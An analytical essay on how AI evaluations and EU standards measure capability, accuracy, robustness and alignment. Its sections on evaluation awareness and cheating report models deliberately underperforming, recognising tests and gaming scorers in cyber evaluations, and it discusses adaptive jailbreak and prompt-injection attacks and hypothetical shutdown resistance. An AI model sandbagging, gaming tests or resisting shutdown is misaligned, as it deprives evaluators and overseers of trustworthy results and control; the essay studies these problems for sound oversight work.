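The percentages are rules of thumb, and according to NAAIMES, the number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets matters more than their share. Reserving items for these sets makes the final score less precise. If a test has 200 items and the laboratory keeps 50 for the final score, the standard error of a score of 83% doubles from 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Dangerous-capability tests are often smaller. A quarter of AISI's 71 cyber tasks is about 18, and a model that failed all 18 might still be able to solve up to 15% of such tasks. A single long exercise, such as the simulated attack on a company network, cannot be split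 into independent items.

The split only keeps evaluators from overstating how good their procedure is, and doesn't show that they found a good one. NAAIMES also wrote its guidance mainly for automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves agent tests, attacks on safeguards and human uplift studies to other documents, though it says many of the same practices apply to agents.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

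The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out how signatories must evaluate these models for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The appendix combines several of the proposals above.

Signatories to the Code must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The techniques must minimize the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately holds back. The company must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, as well as the tools and software with which it expects people to use the model. The Code mentions adapting test-time compute, agent software, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

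The appendix sets out in unusual detail the resources evaluators need: adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate; enough computing for long runs and repeats; and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that lower a score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Besides running its own tests, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it searched early and found none or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

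The Code sets no token budget, number of attempts or pass mark for these tests. That keeps it from going out of date the way the 2.5-million-token limit did, but makes compliance harder to check. The Code defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", but in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* observed that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. An inspector can confirm that a team had 20 days and a large budget, but would need further experiments to find out whether the team missed a better procedure.

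Evaluations must also have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is weaker than the metrologists' definition, and a second team could meet it just by rerunning the company's code, even if that code contains mistakes.

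The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also depends on elicitation. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than an earlier, accepted model on "light-weight benchmarks", and companies must allow a sufficiently wide margin for measurement error. If a company ran those benchmarks only at small compute budgets, the two models could get the same score even if the new one would do much better with more compute. The company could then skip the independent tests most likely to reveal the difference. Comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, as McFadyen and colleagues advise, would reduce that risk but make the benchmarks less light-weight.

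## When the model has seen, recognises or exploits the test

Unlike a steel block on a scale, an AI model can get a good score for reasons unrelated to the property being measured. The test questions may have been in its training data, which evaluators call contamination. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently than it would with real users (evaluation awareness), or find a way to get the marks without doing the task (cheating). A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

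### Contamination

Contamination means a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each problem comes from a bug report on a public software project. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original programmer's fix is also public, so it can easily end up in training data.

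OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The company had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

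Faulty marking gave a greater advantage to models that had already seen the problems. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, a fix could pass only if it included the parameter "edit_only", which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning contained the detail that a later version of the software had added this parameter.

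The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). If solving them requires inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model can score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Evaluation awareness

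Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could hide a dangerous capability. Sometimes the test itself contains clues that it is a test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

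Researchers can measure awareness by asking the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test. The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

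Other researchers search a model's output for remarks about being in a test, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did. Some look instead for signs of awareness in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic reported results from this second method in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, gives the figures.

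| Method | Models | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 12 models | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 | Li and colleagues |
| Searching its output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Remarks in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming | Li and colleagues |
| Searching its output | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rise from 20% to 80% during training | Li and colleagues |
| Searching its output | Six models | Remarks in at most about 6% of samples | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) |
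| Reading its activations | Claude Mythos Preview | Signs in about 29% of transcripts | *Evaluation Awareness* |

These rates are not comparable, because the tests and units differ. Asking the model gives something like an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, although this assumes that it answers honestly. Searching the output gives a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The activations of all six models in the fourth row distinguished tests from real use, though the models rarely mentioned the difference. Mythos Preview's output mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, while its activations pointed to awareness in 6.8% and were ambiguous in another 9.4%. Reflection found that its Beam model mentioned testing about as rarely in most safety tests as in real use, but warned that this is not evidence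 that the model was unaware of being tested.

Measurements of test awareness are also immature. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. They also report that several teams changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals of awareness. So recognising a test can affect a model's results, which matters most for claims about alignment.

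### Cheating

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, for example, an agent has to attack a server through a specified weakness. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

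Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts with an AI tool and found that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs had succeeded by cheating, compared with about 0.3% on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI traced the Cybench cheating to GPT-5, which had found answers online three times, and o3, which had done so once. Looking up an answer during a test resembles contamination, but evaluators can prevent it by cutting off internet access.

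The UK institute, AISI, counted attempts to cheat rather than successes. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor searched the records of cyber tests and found attempts by every model. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). These are minimum rates because the monitor misses some attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and knows of no successful cheating that remains in those scores.

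Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch the model cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, under three scoring rules. Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), discarding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a standard required extra safeguards above a horizon of 50 hours, whether the model needed them would depend on the scoring rule, which few drafters would think to specify.

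In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

### The defeat device

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) compares AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Regulators tested cars on a fixed, public sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software that recognized the test and changed how the car ran during it. The cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory but not on the road. An AI developer could do the same with a published safety test.

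But Volkswagen's engineers installed the defeat device deliberately, and an investigator could find it in the software. A model can adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to, as Gasser and colleagues point out, so there may be no engineer to blame and no identifiable piece of code. A defeat device also changes the car's behaviour by definition, whereas a model may recognize a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would.

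The road test is also harder to copy for AI models. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust in ordinary traffic, but few real users ask a model to help with a weapon. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give the models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the test is.

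### Public or secret tests

Standards bodies normally publish their methods so that tests are fair and reproducible and anyone can object to a bad question. But once the questions of an AI test are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release.

Keeping a test secret hides its mistakes as well as its questions. Some agents had passed SWE-bench tasks by looking up the fix in the project's later history. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how outsiders could check the effect on the leaderboard because the transcripts were public. A company that failed a secret test because of a faulty question would have no way to show that the question was at fault.

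A committee can reduce the conflict by publishing the method, the scoring rules and some sample questions while a trusted body keeps the other questions secret. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and releasing solutions only on request. The public would still have to trust whoever held the secret questions, and the committee could not open those questions to public comment. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to the company's own servers. OpenAI says that having experts write private tests takes a lot of resources.

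Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks but makes results harder to compare. In the earlier example of a system that gets 83% of 200 items right, the standard error was 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference between scores on two independent sets of items is √2 × 2.7, or about 3.8 points. An unchanged system's scores would therefore differ by more than 7 points about 6% of the time, even if both sets were equally hard. A company that failed in June could fairly complain that it would have passed with January's questions. The organizers could adjust for difficulty by trying new questions on older models first, but that costs money and exposes the questions early.

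### Reading transcripts and watching real use

Keeping tests secret or rotating them does not stop a model from exploiting a bad scoring program. To prevent that, evaluators have to close the loopholes and read the transcripts. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows only certain websites in cyber tests. It also rewrote its rules because an old one barred agents from looking up information that a human security researcher would normally use. Tighter restrictions prevent more cheating but can lead evaluators to underestimate a capable model.

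Transcript review can show that a score is too low as well as too high. In the customer service benchmark from the Princeton reliability study, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. When they removed these, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents solved under 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts, so including those tasks had roughly halved the score.

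Critics object that using models to read long transcripts is expensive and reintroduces the errors that model judges make. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behaviour is much easier than doing the whole task. CAISI got better results when it gave its reviewing models the intended solution and combined several verdicts. Reviewers can't rely on a model's own account, though. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that, when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Dubois and colleagues say the field still lacks a standard method of review, so a clause requiring one would have little to refer to. Companies may also refuse to publish transcripts that contain trade secrets, in which case only approved evaluators could check the result.

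Because of evaluation awareness, evaluators need to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use. They can take real conversations, replace the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and look for differences from the new model's test results. But Li and colleagues found that models' judgements still depended on which model had written the original conversation, even after replacing up to nine messages. Checks on real use also raise privacy problems and may come too late for a weapons risk, and another laboratory cannot repeat them because only the company has all the data.

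### Can tests stay independent of the industry?

Gasser and colleagues think better tests will not solve the underlying problem, because AI measurements are part of the industry they assess and are shaped by the same competition. Developers organize their work around benchmark scores, so each measure loses its meaning as models adapt to it. The researchers call this decay inevitable and want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone revalidates it. They also propose a body whose main job is to check the tests, with evaluators who have different incentives.

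SWE-bench Verified fits this account. OpenAI selected its problems, used the scores to track its own models, declared the test no longer useful and recommended a successor that also proved faulty. Outside evaluators are not fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

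An agent can learn about its scorer during a run, but an ordinary test does not change the underlying model. The model changes only if a developer trains on the test or chooses training methods by its results, and a standard can restrict both. The argument that nothing stands between a test and the model's adaptation to it therefore goes too far. AISI also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks that training methods have a large influence. Government institutes found many of these faults in their own tests and published them, although no company required them to. Repeated use also weakens some measurements much less than it weakens a question bank. To do well in the laboratory trial, a model that had memorized every question in a virology benchmark would still have to help a novice grow a virus.

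An expiry date is useful even if test questions do not inevitably lose their value over time. A committee could set one for the question bank and leave the rest of the standard in force, so that it could replace outdated questions without renegotiating the whole text.

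## Measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns many of these measurement problems into legal ones. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which form two groups. The first consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions on university admissions or credit. The second consists of AI systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, if the product needs a third-party check. Many high-risk systems are classifiers, whose accuracy researchers have measured for decades, so numerical requirements should be easier to write for them than for dangerous capabilities.

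### Which words call for a number

The table goes through the five paragraphs of the article, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Does it call for a number? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | A level implies a measurement, but there is no metric, minimum or limit on variation |
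| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, "as appropriate" | No |
| 3 | The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics | Yes, but there is no minimum |
| 4 | Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and those that keep learning must limit harmful feedback loops | No |
| 5 | Systems must be resilient to attack, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks | No, but it lists kinds of attack to guard against |

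Paragraph 3 is the only one that requires a company to state a figure. The company could declare a low figure, but would then have to defend it as "appropriate" under paragraph 1. In most cases the company itself judges whether the figure is appropriate and documents its reasons, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* Authorities can check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million.

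Recital 74 of the AI Act ties the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to the system's purpose and the state of the art. It also mentions the EU's laws on weighing and measuring instruments, and asks the Commission to work with metrology bodies and international partners on measurement methods for AI. Those laws set error limits for instruments such as shop scales, but Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

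"As resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 sounds stricter than "appropriate" in paragraph 1. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) treat the stricter phrase as the definition of "appropriate" for robustness. They add that other articles soften it by letting a company balance one requirement against another and leave an acceptable residual risk.

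An inspector would still find the phrase hard to apply. Suppose one version of a system gets 95% of normal cases and 50% of disturbed cases right, while another gets 88% and 60%. The second is more resilient, but it is unclear whether the company had to give up seven percentage points of accuracy on normal cases to achieve that. Researchers also disagree about whether increasing robustness has to reduce accuracy at all.

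The word "consistently" in paragraph 1 is similarly imprecise. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent performance, but there is no agreed limit on that variance, and the Act does not define "lifecycle".

### How the metric and the population change accuracy

The Commission explained in its request for standards that "accuracy" means how well a system performs its intended task, not the statistical metric of the same name. A company therefore has to choose a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate this choice with apps that look for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. One app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but because melanoma is rare, that figure could be as uninformative as the 99% accuracy of the message filter that flagged nothing.

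Consider a classifier with 95% sensitivity, which means that it flags 95% of melanomas, and 95% specificity, which means that it clears 95% of harmless moles. If half of 10,000 moles are melanomas, it correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250. Its precision, the share of flagged moles that really are melanomas, is 95%. If only 1% of the moles are melanomas, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so

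precision = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The classifier is the same in both cases. The next table adds a useless program that never flags anything. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Metric | Classifier, 50% melanomas | Classifier, 1% melanomas | Useless program, 1% melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 95% | 95% | 99% |
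| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 95% | 16% | Undefined |
| F1 score | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 95% | 50% |

A company that tested the classifier on the first set of moles could truthfully report 95% on every metric. A user who got a warning from the app would probably assume that such warnings were right 95% of the time, but in the general population they would be right about 16% of the time. For paragraph 3 to be useful, a standard would have to make companies declare the test population along with the metric.

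Choosing a metric also means deciding which errors matter most. Suppose a second classifier has 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 10,000 moles with 100 melanomas, it misses 15 melanomas where the first misses 5, but raises only 99 false alarms where the first raises 495. Its statistical accuracy is higher, at 98.9%. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is

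first classifier: 5U + 495  
second classifier: 15U + 99

The first classifier is better if U is greater than 39.6. More data will not show whether a missed cancer is 40 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the idea of such an exchange rate is ethically controversial.

Combined scores include a similar judgement but make it harder to see. The general form of the F1 score is

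F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

where a higher β gives more weight to sensitivity. For the first classifier, with 1% melanomas, F is 0.28 when β is 1 and 0.48 when β is 2. Few readers could work out from either number how many cancers the classifier misses. Reporting each metric separately is clearer, but the company then has to decide how good each one must be.

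An overall figure can also hide poor results for some patients. If sensitivity is 97% for nine tenths of melanoma patients and 77% for the rest, the average is still 95%. The Act's documentation rules therefore require accuracy figures for specific groups. Measuring accuracy for each group can take a lot of data. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 groups, so a test set with 100 melanomas would average fewer than two per group. Several photographs of the same patient add less information than the same number of photographs of different patients, for the same reason that related test questions add less than unrelated ones.

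The company also has to set a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work. They argue that an app that replaces dermatologists in check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform them, while one that only assists family doctors might not need to. Even the app that replaces dermatologists could be compared with either an average dermatologist or the best one.

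That is convincing for the Act as a whole, which covers both university admissions and medical devices, but less so for a single use. A committee on melanoma apps could specify the population, publish its value for U and set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity. People would dispute its choices, but regulators set limits for shop scales even though those also involve policy decisions.

### Noise, shift and attack

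Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change. Random error is unintended noise, such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. In an attack, someone chooses the change most likely to make the system fail.

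Machine-learning researchers study noise, distribution shift and attacks under the heading of robustness. Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act as separating them, with noise and shift under robustness in Article 15(4) and attacks under cybersecurity in Article 15(5). The boundary matters because the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because a company has less control over attackers than over its own faults.

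Evaluators usually measure robustness to noise and shift by comparing accuracy on normal and disturbed data. The result depends on which accuracy metric they use. If noise cut the first classifier's sensitivity from 95% to 50%, it would miss half of all melanomas. But if only 1% of cases were melanomas, its statistical accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.55%, and a company could report that noise had almost no effect. Another limit is that evaluators can test only the shifts they think of.

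Feedback loops can distort the measurement. Suppose doctors take tissue samples only from the moles that the classifier flags, and the company uses the confirmed cases to update and test it. Of every 100 melanomas, the five that the classifier missed never enter the data, so its measured sensitivity is 100% and it never learns from the cases it missed. Paragraph 4 mentions feedback loops only for systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that companies may have to address feedback loops in other systems too, because the loops can reduce accuracy.

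For deliberate attacks, researchers use a worst-case measure. They let an attacker add a change δ to each test image x, as long as its size is no greater than a limit ε. An image counts as correct only if the classifier f gives it the right label y after every permitted change:

robust accuracy = average over all images of min 1[f(x + δ) = y], for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The expression 1[…] is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one change that produces a wrong label makes the minimum 0. The size ‖δ‖ is often measured as the largest change to any one colour value.

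Evaluators estimate robust accuracy with a program that searches for harmful changes, because there are too many possible changes to try them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to eight steps in either direction, there are about 17³⁰⁷² possibilities. If the search fails, a better program might still succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. Formal methods provide a lower limit by proving that no permitted change alters the label. For example, if 500 of 1,000 images are still labelled correctly after the search, and proofs cover 300 of those, the true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 50%. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large models.

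Even an exact robustness figure would apply only to the kinds of changes the test permits. A classifier that withstands tiny changes to pixels may fail if someone rotates the image slightly. For text, researchers have no agreed measure of how big a change is, and adding the three letters of "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Defences that failed stronger tests

The upper limit has often been far too high. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Attack programs usually rely on gradients, which show how a small change to the input affects the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradients misleading or useless, so standard attacks failed though the models were still vulnerable. With attacks designed for these defences, the researchers completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated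 the other.

In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual adjustment. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. A fixed set of attacks suits a standard because every laboratory can run it, but developers can design defences that withstand only those four attacks.

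The same pattern has appeared with language models. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what the model reads. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

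A standard that accepted developers' own figures would have certified many of these defences. A better clause would require testing by people who know how the defence works and try to defeat it. The result would then depend on the testers' skill, as it does in tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What can replace a cybersecurity score

Besides misleading inputs, the cybersecurity threats in paragraph 5 include poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. There is no accepted way to combine measures of resistance to these threats into one score, and an average could mislead. A system that stops 99% of attacks of four kinds and 20% of the fifth averages 83%, but an attacker would choose the fifth. Attackers also change their methods, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee complete protection or anticipate every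 attack.

A standard can instead require companies to prepare for named attacks, test their defences and fix any problems they find. The draft European cybersecurity standard, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, takes this approach. A company first identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The draft then sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack or weakness in paragraph 5.

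The clause on testing covers poisoning, misleading inputs, confidentiality and red-team exercises. It also covers what testers assume the attacker knows and which events in a system's life call for new tests. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests and how strong an attacker it assumed. Some results could be numerical. For instance, a standard could set a maximum time for detecting a simulated poisoning attack.

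The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and has a subclause called "Acceptance criteria". That subclause shares a page with three others, which leaves little room to list pass marks for different systems and attacks. It probably sets out how companies should choose and justify their own limits. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but the outcome then depends heavily on how critically an inspector reads the justification.

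Companies can also meet the cybersecurity requirement through other laws. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts to the extent that it covers the requirements of Article 15. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act confirms a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The first European standard supporting that act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The draft prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company that relies on more general rules still has to show that those rules cover attacks on its model and training data.

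### Where the draft standards stand

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act through a joint committee. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The table shows the main documents relevant to Article 15, with two others for comparison. Enquiry is the stage when national standards bodies review and comment on a draft.

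| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started in August 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still described it that way, based on the committee's plans in January 2026, but the committee has since reorganized the series. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page from the German standards institute DIN, keeps the old title for Part 2 but describes transparency in its summary. DIN now lists accuracy as Part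 4 and robustness as Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft of Part 1, on logging.

None of the published descriptions of these drafts includes a threshold for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. According to StandICT.eu, Part 4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, and is not specific to any sector. A single pass mark for every sector would make little sense. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to regulate procedure and leave the difficult choices to companies and, ultimately, to the authorities.

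The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, also focuses on methods. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes Part 2 as guidance on selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. A company could use this guidance to prove that small changes to the input do not affect a classifier's output, but the company or a regulator would still have to decide which changes matter and what share of cases the proof must cover.

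The quality management standard, which covers process, was finished first, while the two standards closest to measurement are at an early stage. Measurement difficulties may be part of the reason, but they cannot explain all the delays, because the risk management standard is also largely about process and is still listed as under development by Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality portal.

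The whole programme is late. The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission would check every requested draft before enquiry to see whether it could become a harmonised standard. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

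Under a purely procedural standard, a company could choose a metric, set a low pass mark, document both carefully and benefit from a legal presumption that its system was accurate enough. An authority could still challenge that presumption, because a harmonised standard does not replace the requirement in the Act. But the authority would have to argue about the right metric and pass mark for each system, without a number in the standard to rely on.

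Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards. For high-risk AI in those products, the amended Act allows this only if the standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot avoid the assessment this way until standards or common specifications cover accuracy and robustness.

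### The new application dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. Under its Article 1(40), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

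The law attributes the postponement mainly to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. It does not mention immature measurement methods. Whether waiting was wise depends partly on what the standards bodies do with the extra time.

The accuracy and robustness projects began about 16 months before the first deadline. The plan for prEN 18282 allows eight months from enquiry to publication. On the same schedule, the two new drafts would have to reach enquiry by about April 2027 to be published by December, which would leave companies no time to apply them before the rules took effect.

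Many high-risk systems will also be exempt at first. The requirements apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital or bank could therefore use an older classifier for years without its maker having to declare an accuracy figure under Article 15.

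## Whether standards can require alignment without agreed measures

Alignment, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers and users want from it, has no agreed unit, test or scale. By contrast, a program that classifies skin moles can be scored for accuracy, even if people disagree about which figure to report. A company that declared its model aligned would also be predicting the model's behaviour in situations that have mostly not arisen yet, such as an agent's first real chance to disable its own off switch.

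### What a clause could require

"Alignment" is too broad for a clause, so a committee would probably choose something narrower:

- honesty: the model does not assert what it has reason to treat as false, or otherwise try to mislead
- acceptance of shutdown: it lets authorized people stop it, and does nothing to prevent, delay or undo this
- absence of scheming: it does not secretly pursue a goal that its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate.

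Honesty differs from accuracy, because a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not lying. A tester therefore has to see what the model answers when it has no reason to lie, then give it a reason to lie and ask again.

All three are propensities, which describe how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A capability is something a model can do, even if it never does it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a capability, namely a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

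### Why propensity is harder to measure

One genuine success proves that a model has a capability. No single result settles a propensity, because the rate depends on the situation. Suppose an agent resists 0.1% of orders to stop during routine work, but 20% of those that arrive when a long job is almost finished. Its overall rate depends on the mix:

| Where the orders are given | Share that interrupt an almost finished job | Overall rate of resistance |
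|---|---|---|
| A test with equal numbers of both situations | 50% | 10% |
| A company that runs many long jobs | 10% | 2.1% |
| A company that runs almost none | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each situation is in real use, and show that the resulting risk estimates can differ about tenfold between systems with similar scores. A company can estimate those frequencies from its logs for everyday harms, but it has few or no logs of the situations that matter most for loss of control.

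The worst cases are also rare and easy to miss. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three incidents but overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, filtered them down to 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as severe.

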